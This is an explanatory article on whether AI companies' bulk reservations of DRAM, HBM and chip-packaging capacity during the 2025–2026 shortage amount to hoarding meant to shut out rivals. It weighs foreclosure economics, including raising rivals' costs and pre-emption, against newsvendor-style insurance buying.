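# Hoarding of scarce AI hardware and whether it shuts competitors out

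## What is scarce and how it is bought

Hoarding means holding or reserving more of a scarce good than one expects to use. Since 2025, people have applied the word to companies in the AI industry, which reserve memory chips, factory capacity and AI processors years ahead during a severe shortage of all three. Some observers believe these companies are buying partly to keep hardware away from competitors. Others see ordinary insurance, since a company that runs out of chips can lose far more than one left with a surplus. Governments also buy and restrict these goods, and they often say openly that they want a rival country to go without. Assessing these motives requires knowing what is scarce, who is buying it, and how firmly they have committed to pay.

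### From wafer to data center

An AI server starts as two sets of silicon wafers in different factories. On one set, a manufacturer prints processors with the smallest circuits available, known as leading-edge logic. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines for this. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured how concentrated each step of the AI supply chain is and, citing work from 2021, put 92% of leading-edge logic production in Taiwan. TSMC accounts for most of that production.

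The other wafers become DRAM, the working memory of nearly all computers. Samsung and SK hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of it. *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts their combined share of world supply at 95%. Their share of revenue in the latest figures, for the third quarter of 2026, is 87%, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026), which relays data from the market researcher TrendForce. The Chinese maker CXMT, the fourth largest, probably accounts for most of the rest.

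Some of the DRAM goes into high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Memory makers stack DRAM dies (single chips cut from the wafer) and connect them vertically so that data can reach a processor fast enough for AI work. TSMC then mounts the processor and HBM side by side, mostly with its CoWoS technique. This step, called advanced packaging, produces a working accelerator, which is a chip built for AI calculations, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU. Server builders add general-purpose processors, which need ordinary DRAM, so an AI data center uses both kinds of memory.

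| Step | Main suppliers | Largest share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM | Samsung, SK hynix, Micron | Samsung 37.8%, SK hynix 28.7%, Micron 20.6% (revenue, Q3 2026) | Evertiq |
| HBM | The same three | About 57% for the largest (2025) | Akimitsu |
| EUV machines | ASML | 100% | Akimitsu |
| Leading-edge logic | Mostly TSMC | 92% in Taiwan | Akimitsu |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | TSMC | 90% | Akimitsu |
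| Accelerators | Nvidia | About 86% | Akimitsu |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 63% for the three together | Akimitsu |
| Use of frontier models | About a dozen providers | 19% for the largest | Akimitsu |

The HBM row is probably out of date. Rojas (2026), in *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*, reports that Samsung's share of HBM rose from 21% to 33% between the first and second quarters of 2026. If this single news report is right, market positions are less fixed than they appear in the table.

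Akimitsu compares steps in the supply chain using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of suppliers' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and dividing 10,000 by a score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would be just as concentrated. HBM scores 4,174, equivalent to 2.4 firms. Packaging scores 8,100, or barely more than one firm. Frontier models, measured by use, score about 1,150, or close to nine firms. A fairly crowded field of model developers therefore depends on a handful of suppliers, so one large contract with a supplier could matter to all of them.

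Memory is the best-documented shortage. Newswav's *AI boom is reshaping the global memory industry* calls packaging an equally critical constraint, because packaging plants have to bond very large chips with extreme precision and have grown more slowly than AI demand. Newswav is a minor outlet, so this claim deserves less weight than the memory data. Electricity is a separate problem. According to Akimitsu, a new generator in the United States typically waits about five years for a grid connection, so a company can end up owning accelerators it cannot power.

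### Why more HBM means less ordinary memory

HBM and ordinary DRAM are made on the same kind of wafer. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, Micron engineer Raghu Sreeramaneni said HBM needs about three times the wafer area of DDR5, the current standard for ordinary DRAM, to store the same amount of data, and that the gap grows with every generation. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* attributes the difference to HBM's parallel design. A die of HBM4, the newest generation, has 256 separate memory banks, compared with 32 on a DDR5 die. HBM4 gets its speed by running these banks in parallel, which requires extra data paths, power lines and vertical connections that take up room.

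Suppose a factory starts 100 wafers a month, all for DDR5, and gets 300 units of memory from them. It then moves 20 of those wafers to HBM, which cuts their output from 60 units to 20. Buyers of ordinary memory lose 60 units and AI buyers gain 20, so total output falls by 40 units even though the factory starts as many wafers as before. This drop in output, which can happen without any hoarding, is the core of the shortage.

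Recent prices and forecasts suggest that a wafer of HBM may now earn less than a wafer of ordinary DRAM, although higher earnings are the usual explanation for the switch to HBM. Tom's Hardware put the price of HBM at about five times that of DDR5 per bit in August 2026. With HBM taking three times the wafer area per bit, that would make a wafer of HBM worth roughly 1.7 wafers of DDR5. *DRAM连续10个月刷新最高价* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网, has a DDR5 chip selling in bulk for about $52 in October, or $3.25 per gigabit if it is the standard 16-gigabit chip. TrendForce's 2027 range for HBM4 is $3 to $5.50 per gigabit, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). At those prices, the extra wafer area would make HBM earn less per wafer than DDR5. The comparison is rough because it sets an October price beside a forecast for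 the next year, but it suggests that makers now keep some of their HBM lines running because they have already promised the output.

Within ordinary DRAM, PC memory is also getting scarcer because manufacturers are cutting back on it and expanding server memory first. 财联社's *10月DRAM价格再创新高，机构：四季度涨价态势延续* (2026) cites a forecast that South Korean output of PC DRAM will fall by more than 20% in 2027. CSIS quotes some estimates that data centers will consume 50% to 70% of all memory chips made in 2026.

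Some of the shortage came from bad timing. Reuters' *The AI frenzy is driving a new global supply chain crisis*, a late 2025 investigation based on almost 40 interviews, describes how Samsung and Micron planned to stop making DDR4, the previous memory standard, because Chinese competitors were pushing into cheap memory and HBM looked like a better business. Then companies began replacing older data centers and PCs, and phones sold better than expected, which increased demand for DDR4. Samsung later extended DDR4 production.

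### Why new factories take years

High prices will eventually bring more supply, but a memory executive told Reuters that new capacity takes at least two years to build. Micron's two new plants in Idaho will not open before 2027, according to CSIS, and the large Korean projects will also take years. The consultancy Deloitte, cited by Rojas, expects no meaningful new capacity until 2029 or 2030. These dates differ partly because of how new capacity is defined, since a factory can open long before it runs at full volume.

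The makers also have reason to hesitate. A factory approved in 2026 won't have chips to sell until 2028 or later, and if AI spending has fallen by then, the owner is left with an idle plant. The memory market has had such gluts before. Forecasts for those years conflict. Roach (2026), in *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*, reported that SK hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, said in July 2026 that 2027 would be the worst year and that the shortage would last until about 2030. Ten days later Wang (2026), in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, described investors who worried about a glut. Kwak's forecast may be right, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because he made it on the day his company listed its shares on Nasdaq and a seller of memory gains when customers believe that scarcity will last.

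### Prices from mid-2025 to late 2026

DRAM makers' inventories fell from 13 to 17 weeks in late 2024 to three to eight weeks in July 2025 and two to four weeks that October, according to TrendForce figures cited by Reuters. Samsung then raised some server memory prices by up to 60%. Price rises became much larger in 2026. The table gives TrendForce's figures for contract prices of conventional DRAM (all DRAM except HBM), which makers and large customers negotiate monthly or quarterly.

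| Quarter | Change on the previous quarter | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2026 | +90% to 95% | Tom's Hardware |
| Q2 2026 | +58% to 63% | Tom's Hardware |
| Q3 2026 | +13% to 18% | Tom's Hardware |
| Q4 2026 (forecast) | +10% to 15% | Evertiq |
| Q1 2027 (forecast) | +5% to 10% | EconoTimes |
| Q2 2027 (forecast) | +3% to 8% | EconoTimes |
| Q3 and Q4 2027 (forecast) | 0% to 5% each | EconoTimes |

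Together, the increases in the first three quarters of 2026 brought the price to 3.4 to 3.8 times its late-2025 level. Counterpoint, another research firm, supports a rise of this scale. It found that DRAM revenue rose 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 while shipments rose only about 4%, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. Buyers were therefore paying about four and a half times as much for each unit of memory.

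Prices rose at different rates for different products. The price of the DDR5 chip that cost $52 in October had only slightly more than doubled since the end of 2025. An older DDR4 chip common in PCs reached $27.50 that month, up from $2.90 in June 2016, when the price tracker DRAMeXchange began recording it. In American shops, the price of a typical 32-gigabyte memory kit rose from $110–$140 in August 2025 to about $392 a year later.

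By the end of 2026 the market looked mixed. PC memory prices were still setting records in November but rising more slowly, and *낸드값 23개월 만에 꺾였다…D램 상승폭도 둔화* (2026), in the Korean business daily 이데일리, reported the first price fall in 23 months for a common type of NAND flash, the chips that store data when the power is off. Spot prices, which traders pay for immediate delivery, had weakened earlier. *D램·낸드 현물가격 약세…값 내려도 구매자 '관망'* (서, 2026) described sellers cutting prices in mid-November to clear stock while buyers held off, hoping for further falls.

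The slowdown does not mean that supply has recovered. TrendForce attributes it to price ceilings in long contracts and to PC and phone makers who cannot absorb much more. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, quotes industry sources who expect the leading makers' memory supply to shrink by 30% to 50% over two to three quarters, whereas TrendForce expects shipments to grow in the fourth quarter. Both could be right if Han's sources mean the memory left over for buyers without big contracts. A fall of that size across the whole industry would be very hard to reconcile with factories running at full capacity.

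The price of memory has become a serious matter for AI companies. Akimitsu uses a standard result from economics: if an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in the input's price raises that cost by about θ%. For gallium, a metal that chips need in tiny amounts, θ is close to zero, so the only real danger is not getting any. But TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory (DRAM and NAND) will take 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026, so a further 10% rise in memory prices would raise that spending by nearly 5%. TrendForce's 2027 figure of 68% is harder to believe. Combined with its forecast that total spending will grow by 50%, it implies that spending on everything except memory will fall by almost a tenth, even though Nvidia forecasts 70% more revenue that year.

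### Who buys what

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, mostly rent computing time from a cloud company or take delivery of finished servers, so they don't buy the memory themselves. Nvidia orders the HBM for its accelerators from the memory makers, books the packaging at TSMC and sells the finished product. Its outstanding commitments to suppliers, mostly for memory, had reached $279 billion by August 2026, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Supply Commitments Soar to $279B as Memory Costs Surge* (2026).

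Cloud companies buy accelerators from Nvidia and others, and ordinary server DRAM directly from the memory makers. In the third quarter of 2026, North American cloud companies placed additional orders for server modules just after signing multi-year contracts. Evertiq names those additional orders as the main reason contract prices rose. PC and phone makers buy from the same three memory makers, usually on shorter terms.

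The company that reserves memory is often not the one that trains models, which complicates any accusation of hoarding. If Nvidia reserves more HBM than it needs, other chip designers, such as AMD, suffer first, while labs that buy from Nvidia may even benefit. A lab that wanted to deprive another lab of memory would usually have to act through a supplier that sells to both. Google is the main exception because it designs accelerators, runs a cloud and trains frontier models, so it has both a motive and the means. Amazon comes close, since it has its own Trainium chips.

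### How firm is the promise?

Announced deals range from nonbinding statements of interest to contracts that require the buyer to pay whatever happens, but headlines tend to describe them all as purchases.

A letter of intent is the weakest kind of commitment. It records a planned deal and normally obliges neither side to buy or deliver. OpenAI's October 2025 deals with Samsung and SK hynix, for up to 900,000 wafers a month by 2029, began as letters of intent. Since a buyer can withdraw at little cost, the parties can write in almost any quantity.

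A supply commitment is a purchase or capacity reservation that a company has promised its suppliers and reports in its accounts. Investors and auditors read those accounts, so the figure is much more reliable than one in a press release. The figure doesn't show how much the buyer would owe after cancelling, which depends on the contract.

That contract is increasingly a long-term agreement covering several years. Demand for these agreements rose early in the shortage. The president of Winbond, a small Taiwanese maker, told Reuters that one customer had asked for a six-year agreement. The agreement fixes quantities but may let the price move within limits. A ceiling protects the buyer if prices keep climbing, and a floor protects the seller if they collapse. According to TrendForce, price ceilings now cover nearly half of the volume that customers buy.

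With a prepayment, the buyer also hands over part of the money before delivery. The maker can put it toward a factory, and a buyer who backs out risks losing it. 이 (2026), in *D램 장기계약 뜯어보니…삼성은 '선수금', SK하이닉스는 '시장가 반영'*, found that the Korean makers protect themselves differently, Samsung with prepayments and SK hynix with prices that follow the market. Both now have to consider the end of the boom, since some forecasts have DRAM prices leveling off in late 2027 and falling in 2028.

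Take-or-pay contracts are the strictest, because the buyer pays for the agreed volume even if it takes less. Say a company contracts for 100 units at $10 each but needs only 60. It owes $1,000 whether or not it takes the other 40, so it will probably take them and store or resell them. A full warehouse in 2028 could therefore result from an honest forecasting error in 2026.

Open-ended orders do not fit on this scale because they have no fixed quantity to compare with the buyer's needs. In October 2025 Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta told Micron that they would take as much as it could deliver, whatever the price, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. The companies may have been trying to buy up the whole supply, or they may have been afraid of running out. It is impossible to tell which from the order alone.

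### Excess, sacrifice and exclusion

Accusing a company of hoarding AI hardware to shut out rivals involves three claims that need different evidence. *Excess* means the buyer takes more than it expects to use. *Sacrifice* means the purchase is profitable only because it harms rivals. *Exclusion* means rivals cannot get enough of the input to compete; having to pay more for it does not count. Economists call this kind of exclusion input foreclosure, and they usually have in mind a company that owns the bottleneck. In AI hardware, the suspected company is typically a customer of the bottleneck's owner, so it has to outbid everyone else to get the same result.

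Any of the three can occur alone. For example, chip designers A and B buy HBM from the same makers. A expects to need 40 units next year but reserves 50, because a missed product launch would cost it more than ten spare units would. The makers have plenty left, so B gets all it wants. A has bought to excess, but neither of the other two has occurred.

Now suppose A reserves only the 40 units it needs, but pays the maker a large premium for a clause that forbids sales to B. The clause does nothing for A's own products, so the premium can only pay off if B is hurt. But B finds another supplier and ships on time, so A gains nothing. A has made a sacrifice, but it holds no excess hardware and has not excluded B.

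In the last case, A's chips sell so well that it needs 90 of the 100 units that exist. It pays the market price and uses every one. B needs 30 but can buy only 10, so it cancels its product, even though A stockpiled nothing and spent nothing to harm B.

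## The case that buying is meant to shut rivals out

A company that buys hardware to hurt a competitor pays immediately for a benefit that may never come. Economists have long raised the same doubt about predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss until a rival closes and then raises its prices. The losses are certain, but the later profits depend on the rival giving up and nobody taking its place. The case that AI companies are buying to exclude others rests on work from the 1980s that showed how a company can harm its rivals without taking that risk.

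### Raising rivals' costs

In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) proposed that a company could make its rivals' inputs more expensive. A rival with higher costs soon cuts its output, so the company can raise its own price or take market share right away. For this to work, the rival does not have to go out of business, and the company does not need more money than the rival.

The company usually has to pay more for the input too. Its profit still rises if, at its current output, the price it can charge goes up by more than its own average cost. Suppose each product needs one unit of memory, the price of memory rises by $10, and customers pay $7 more for the product. A rival that buys all its memory on the market earns $3 less on every sale. A company that makes half of its memory pays only $5 more per unit on average, so it earns $2 more on every sale.

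No frontier lab makes memory, but a buyer whose contract caps the price is in a similar position to a company that does. Such caps are now common, so many companies are partly protected and can gain on their competitors when memory prices rise, even if they did nothing to cause the increase. The gain itself is therefore poor evidence of a plan to shut rivals out.

A company can push up the price of an input by buying more of it than it otherwise would. Salop and Scheffman (1986), in *Cost-Raising Strategies*, called this overbuying. Under their test, a company overbuys if the last unit it buys earns less than it adds to the company's costs, including the higher price the company now pays on all its other units. The company makes up the difference only through the damage to its rivals. Anyone alleging deliberate exclusion has to prove this sacrifice. Salop and Scheffman conceded that it may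 be hard to measure, and they also offered a more lenient test, under which a company overbuys only if it pays more for a unit than the value of what the unit produces.

They even worked out a case in which the buyer has no use for the input. In an illustrative version, the number of products customers buy is 100 minus the price, so they buy 55 at a price of 45. There are 20 units of the input, and rivals need one for each product. The leading company doesn't need the input, and each product costs it 10 to make. If the leader buys none of the input, rivals make 20 products, and the leader does best by charging 45. It then sells 35 products and earns a profit of 1,225.

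If the leader buys five units of the input that it has no use for and stores them, rivals can make only 15 products. The price of the input rises from 25 to 30, so the five units cost the leader 150. But the leader now sells five more products at a profit of 35 each, which brings in 175 and leaves it 25 ahead.

Salop (2005), in *Anticompetitive Overbuying by Power Buyers*, called purchases like these "naked overbuying" and considered them unusual. Far more often, a company that overbuys turns the extra input into extra products. The closest historical case is the aluminum maker Alcoa. Krattenmaker and Salop (1986), in *Anticompetitive Exclusion*, described how Alcoa got some electric utilities to promise not to supply power to other aluminum producers, apparently without buying any electricity from the utilities itself. They also suggested that Alcoa bought more bauxite, the ore for aluminum,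 than it needed, but presented this as only one interpretation of the court's findings.

Krattenmaker and Salop also explained why a huge contract may not harm rivals. A buyer that signs up one supplier stops competing for what the other suppliers make. If a company would have bought 40 of the 100 available units anyway, reserving them leaves its rivals with the same 60 as before. Rivals lose out if the buyer takes more than it otherwise would have, or if it ties up the cheapest suppliers and leaves the expensive ones. The size of an order is therefore weak evidence of exclusion unless we know how much the buyer would have ordered without any wish to hurt others.

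### Why a leader can outbid a rival

Offering the supplier more money may not save a rival that is about to lose its supply. The economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery gave a reason for this in 1982, writing about patents. Salant (1982) summarized their thesis in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, writing that even a monopolist that is bad at research has reason to outspend better researchers and reach the patent office first. Economists call this pre-emption, and the same reasoning applies to a scarce block of memory.

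Suppose a leading AI company earns 100 if it has a market to itself and 40 if a rival enters. The rival would earn 30. One block of memory chips is for sale, and the rival cannot enter without it. The rival will pay up to 30 for the block, while the leader will pay up to 60, because that is what it loses if the rival enters. The leader wins with a bid just over 30 and keeps about 70, which is better than 40. It would make the same bid even if it had no use for the chips and planned to leave them idle.

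The leader can afford to outbid its rival because competition reduces total profit. The two companies together would earn 70, while one alone would earn 100. Under competition, customers would get much of the difference through lower prices, but they don't bid. Krattenmaker and Salop gave an example in which exclusion brings the buyer 100 and costs its rivals 50 and consumers 75. The losses exceed the gain, but the buyer still wins the bidding because each consumer would rather let someone else pay to keep the market open.

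Shutting the rival out is no longer worthwhile if two more blocks of memory are for sale, each large enough for the rival to enter the market. The rival would pay up to 30 for any one block, so the leader would have to buy all three at about 30 each, spending about 90 to protect 60.

| Blocks for sale | Cost of buying them all | Leader's profit if it buys them all | Leader's profit if the rival enters |
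|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| 2 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | 40 |

The cost could be higher than in the table. Once the leader has spent 60 on two blocks, it cannot get that money back, and the third block is worth 60 to it. The last seller can therefore hold out for far more than 30. Krattenmaker and Salop thought that such holdouts would mostly affect how the buyer and sellers divide the profit. They expected a large buyer to gain some power over prices, though rarely a full monopoly. That is reasonable when each extra unit the buyer takes weakens its rivals a little more. In the example, however, the rival can enter if the leader misses even one block, so the leader wastes its money if it buys only two of the three.

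Pre-emption also fails if the rival would do the leader little harm. If the market were growing so fast that the leader would still earn 80 with the rival present, the leader would pay only 20 to keep the rival out, and the rival would get the block with a bid of 30.

Other economists soon challenged Gilbert and Newbery's result. Salant showed that it depended on an unstated assumption that nobody could resell the patent. With resale, the better researcher always wins the race. Companies can also resell memory and rent out computing power, but that would not help the rival in the example, because the leader would want at least 60 for its block and the rival would offer only 30. Resale could make pre-emption more expensive, though, because a speculator who bought the block first could charge the leader almost 60.

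Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly*, found that when the outcome of research is uncertain, the established company wins the patent less than half the time. A memory contract is less uncertain than a research project, but the leader still cannot be sure that the rival needs that block of memory, since the rival might find other hardware or learn to do more with less.

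### When several leaders would benefit

Frontier AI has several leading companies, which creates a problem that the example leaves out. Suppose two leaders earn 50 each, but would earn only 30 each if a newcomer entered and earned 25. Together the leaders would lose 40, so they could outbid the newcomer for the memory it needs. But each would lose only 20, so neither would pay more than that alone, and the newcomer would get the memory unless they shared the cost.

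Now suppose the newcomer would cost each leader 30. Either could afford to block it, but each would be better off if the other paid, so both may wait too long. Exclusion benefits every established company, including those that contributed nothing, so companies will tend to spend less on it than their combined interest would justify.

Krattenmaker and Salop also concluded that a company with a large market share gains more from a price increase, so it can pay more to bring one about. Exclusion is most likely when one large company faces small rivals.

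### How well AI hardware fits the theory

Exclusion is therefore plausible when there are few suppliers, new supply takes a long time, rivals have no good substitute, and one buyer gains enough to cover the full cost alone. The memory market meets the first two conditions because it has three main makers and factories are slow to build. Current accelerators from Nvidia and Google all depend on HBM, so switching chip designers does not avoid the shortage.

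Memory also takes up enough of the big cloud companies' budgets for its price to matter. This isn't true of every input. Salop observed, for example, that doubling the price of spark plugs would barely change the price of a car.

Even temporary exclusion could hurt a competitor. If new factories ease the shortage only in 2028 or later, a company that locks up supply in 2026 could delay a competitor by two years, which is a long time in AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions of a tabletop game in which players ran governments and AI companies. Disruptions to chip supply slowed AI development in the game but did not stop it. All players tried to accumulate computing power, but they would have done so whether or not they wanted to deprive anyone. The sessions are also weak evidence about real companies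 because the players weren't spending their own money.

The theory is weakest on the buyer's incentive. Even the largest provider of frontier models accounts for only about a fifth of use, so if it paid to keep one competitor out, the other providers would collect most of the benefit. The targeted competitor would also bid hard for the hardware. Krattenmaker and Salop compared a company that must have an input or leave the market to an airline that needs an airport gate. Such a company will bid up to the value of all its future profits, so a frontier lab whose investors expect enormous profits would bid very high.

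The argument is much stronger for Nvidia than for OpenAI, although OpenAI has received the more colorful accusations. Nvidia dominates the sale of accelerators, so it would keep most of the gain from holding back another chip designer, and it orders memory and packaging itself.

### The accusation against OpenAI

In *Sam Altman's Dirty DRAM Deal*, a post from late 2025, the hardware commentator Tom, who runs the YouTube channel Moore's Law Is Dead, accused OpenAI of trying to starve its competitors. The post concerns OpenAI's October 2025 deals with Samsung and SK hynix, which Tom put at 40% of the world's DRAM supply. It seemed to Tom that "a primary goal of these deals was to deprive the market", in addition to protecting OpenAI's own supply.

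Tom infers that OpenAI meant to shut rivals out, but cites no statement by anyone at the company. The first evidence is secrecy, since neither memory maker knew how much the other was promising, according to unnamed industry sources. OpenAI was also ordering unfinished wafers, apparently before deciding what kind of memory to make from them. Tom argues that OpenAI had a motive because Google, Anthropic and others were catching up.

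A simpler explanation for the secrecy is that it gets the buyer a better price. Tom makes the same point, saying that the terms would probably have been different if Samsung had known about SK hynix's deal. Buying unfinished wafers is also weak evidence of a plan to shut rivals out, because OpenAI was planning as far ahead as 2029, and a buyer can hardly know that early what kind of memory its accelerators will use.

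Tom also speculated about the wafers piling up in warehouses. But as The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Locked Up 40% of Global RAM With No Obligation to Buy* points out, the agreements were only letters of intent, so signing them could not by itself keep memory from OpenAI's rivals. Kotaku later quoted another YouTube channel, Hardware Canucks, which speculated that OpenAI may never have intended to turn the letters into orders.

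A non-binding letter could still raise rivals' costs, and this may be the best version of the case against OpenAI. Salop described a bidder who pushes up the price at an auction and then lets a competitor win, so that the competitor pays more while the bidder pays nothing. Tom gives a somewhat similar account of what followed the October announcement, in which cloud providers, computer makers and rival AI companies panicked and bought whatever they could find when inventories were already low.

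But OpenAI's data centers need memory too, so its own costs went up with everyone else's. Driving up the price would make sense for OpenAI only if it had some protection that its rivals lacked, such as a large supply at a fixed price, which nonbinding letters do not provide.

### Keeping AI off personal devices

Burch (2026), in *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?*, suggested that the buying might be aimed at people who could otherwise run AI on their own phones and computers. Burch works for the research arm of Contrary, an investment firm. The argument is that AI labs make money largely by charging for inference, the running of a trained model, and a customer with a good enough model on a laptop has less reason to pay for it. According to Burch, as of 2025, models on consumer hardware could match a frontier model's performance about a year after its launch.

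Those models need memory, and one with 7 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) takes up about 14 gigabytes if each parameter uses 16 bits. Burch says iPhones have 3 to 12 gigabytes and typical laptops have 8 to 16, and expects the shortage to cut some basic phones from 8 gigabytes to 4. Labs might therefore be "deliberately cornering memory supply to preclude the possibility of on-device inference", but Burch raises this as a hypothetical and calls aggressive planning for future needs the most straightforward explanation.

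The motive is believable. Burch cites research suggesting that labs spend roughly as much on inference as on training, so losing inference customers to on-device models could leave about half of the labs' computing capacity idle. Aravind Srinivas, the chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, has called on-device inference the biggest threat to data centers. Phone and laptop buyers would also be easy to outbid, because millions of them cannot pool their money to keep memory cheap and the device makers who bid on their behalf have thin margins.

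But the benefit would go to every company that sells AI from the cloud, while OpenAI alone would be paying for it. This is an extreme case of the problem of several leaders. Software also offers a way around the shortage. Storing each parameter in 4 bits cuts the 14 gigabytes to 3.5, and Burch estimates that also removing half of the parameters would let a device hold a model eight times as large as before. These methods reduce accuracy somewhat, though often not by much.

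OpenAI's behavior is mixed evidence at best. It has released Whisper, a speech recognition model that people can run offline, which would be odd for a company determined to keep AI in the cloud. But Whisper only transcribes and translates speech, so it takes no business from ChatGPT. Burch's main evidence of a plan is an estimate that OpenAI ordered over three times as many wafers as its data centers need. Even if that estimate is right, it doesn't show why OpenAI ordered the extra wafers.

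Burch also relays a broader suspicion from social media that companies want people to have too little storage at home, so that they must rent cloud space in data centers that AI failed to fill. This is implausible as a purchasing strategy, because a company that expected its data centers to be half empty could save far more by building fewer of them than it could earn by buying memory at record prices to keep it out of people's laptops.

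### What companies have said

Companies' own statements are less dramatic. In April 2026 OpenAI sent its investors a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". The Substack newsletter taekim quoted it at length in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. OpenAI wrote that scale had become "a real differentiator" and that its lead over Anthropic mattered "because compute is now a product constraint". It planned to have 30 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2030 and had already identified more than 8.

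Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) reported that OpenAI sent the memo after Anthropic announced Mythos, a more powerful model. According to Quartz (2026), both companies were moving toward public share offerings, so OpenAI had an incentive to make its lead sound large and lasting.

The memo is good evidence that OpenAI sees a competitor's shortage of computing power as an advantage. That gives OpenAI a motive to shut rivals out, but none of the published quotations are about taking supply away from Anthropic. OpenAI explained its advantage by what it could do with more capacity, such as serving hundreds of millions of people and being more generous to developers.

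OpenAI's own forecast is also evidence against a plan to lock Anthropic out. OpenAI estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts in 2025, compared with 1.9 for itself, and expected Anthropic to reach 7 or 8 gigawatts by the end of 2027. OpenAI would be unlikely to tell investors that Anthropic would grow fivefold in two years if it thought it was cutting off Anthropic's supply.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had a different complaint about other AI companies' spending. In December 2025 he said that some of them were "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless risks, and two months later he suggested that some had not worked out what those risks were. Amodei had more reason than most to notice an attempt to deprive Anthropic of hardware, but in these remarks he described carelessness. He was also defending his own decision to spend less, so he was not a neutral judge.

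OpenAI has told politicians that reserving computing capacity early is a form of security. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to the leaders of Congress in May recommending that the American government secure computing capacity before it needs it. He compared this to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the country's emergency stock of oil. The letter is about the government's needs, and OpenAI would probably benefit as a supplier of models. It is also weak evidence of OpenAI's private motives, since no company would admit to Congress that it was trying to shut out its competitors.

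Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, came closer to acknowledging an effect on rivals. In an April 2026 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether Nvidia's real protection from competition was that it had locked up years of scarce memory, logic and packaging, so that a competitor might design a good accelerator but be unable to get the parts to build it. Huang replied that Nvidia's ability to make such commitments was one of the things that would be "hard for someone else to do". He was accepting that the commitments give Nvidia an edge over other chip designers, but they would do so even if Nvidia had ordered only what it expected its customers to buy.

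## The case that buying is ordinary insurance against shortage

A company may order far more hardware than it expects to use even if it isn't thinking about its rivals. It has to order a year or more ahead, when it can only guess at its needs, and running short usually costs more than having some left over.

### How much to order when need is uncertain

Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a street seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. Suppose a cloud company expects to need 100 units of memory next year. Its actual need is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 30, so it has about a two-in-three chance of needing between 70 and 130 units. Each missing unit costs the company 40 in lost business, and each surplus unit costs it 10 in storage and lost value.

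The company can work out its order one unit at a time. It has roughly a 50% chance of needing the 101st unit, so buying that unit saves 20 and wastes 5 on average. Each further unit is less likely to be needed. By the 125th, the chance is 20% and the unit saves and wastes 8 on average, so the company should stop there.

*Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) gives the general rule that if a missing unit costs p and a surplus unit costs h, the best order covers the buyer's need with probability p/(p + h). In the example, that is 40/50, or 0.8. On a bell curve, 80% of outcomes fall below a point about 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, so the best order is 100 + 0.84 × 30, or about 125.

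On average the company ends up with 29 unused units, which looks wasteful. But if it ordered only 100, shortages and surpluses together would cost it an average of 598, compared with 420 for an order of 125. The best order changes a great deal with the two costs:

| Cost of a missing unit | Cost of a surplus unit | Chance of covering need | Best order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 20% | 75 |
| 25 | 25 | 50% | 100 |
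| 40 | 10 | 80% | 125 |
| 190 | 10 | 95% | 149 |
| 990 | 10 | 99% | 170 |

Uncertainty matters as much as cost. If the standard deviation were 60 instead of 30, the company in the example should order 150. AI companies are reserving hardware for 2028 and beyond, and few of them can predict their needs that far ahead to within a factor of two.

A surplus may cost nothing during a shortage. DRAM prices rose so fast in 2026 that a company that had bought too much at the end of 2025 could have sold the excess at a large profit. The newsvendor rule then sets no upper limit on the order, so the company should buy as much as it can afford and suppliers will sell. Buying for this reason is speculation, a motive separate from insurance and exclusion, and it should be fading now that prices are rising more slowly.

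### How buyers explain their orders

Dario Amodei criticized other AI companies' spending in February 2026 while explaining to Patel how Anthropic decides how much computing power to buy. His explanation was close to the newsvendor problem. Anthropic has to reserve data centers one or two years ahead. Its revenue had been growing tenfold every year and was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026, so two more years of such growth would bring it to $1 trillion. But Amodei said that if Anthropic bought enough computing power to support $1 trillion in revenue and took in $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy.

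Anthropic therefore bought enough for very good outcomes, but not enough for another two years of tenfold growth. Fortune (2026) noted that the company accepts it may have to turn some business away. A small surplus costs a lab little, but a very large one bankrupts it, so a lab without rich backers should apply the rule more cautiously than the example suggests.

Amodei also said that a lab that overestimates demand loses money but has plenty of computing power for research, while one that underestimates it makes good profits but has none left for research. Spare accelerators at a frontier lab would therefore rarely sit idle, so overbuying costs a lab less than it costs a company that only rents out servers.

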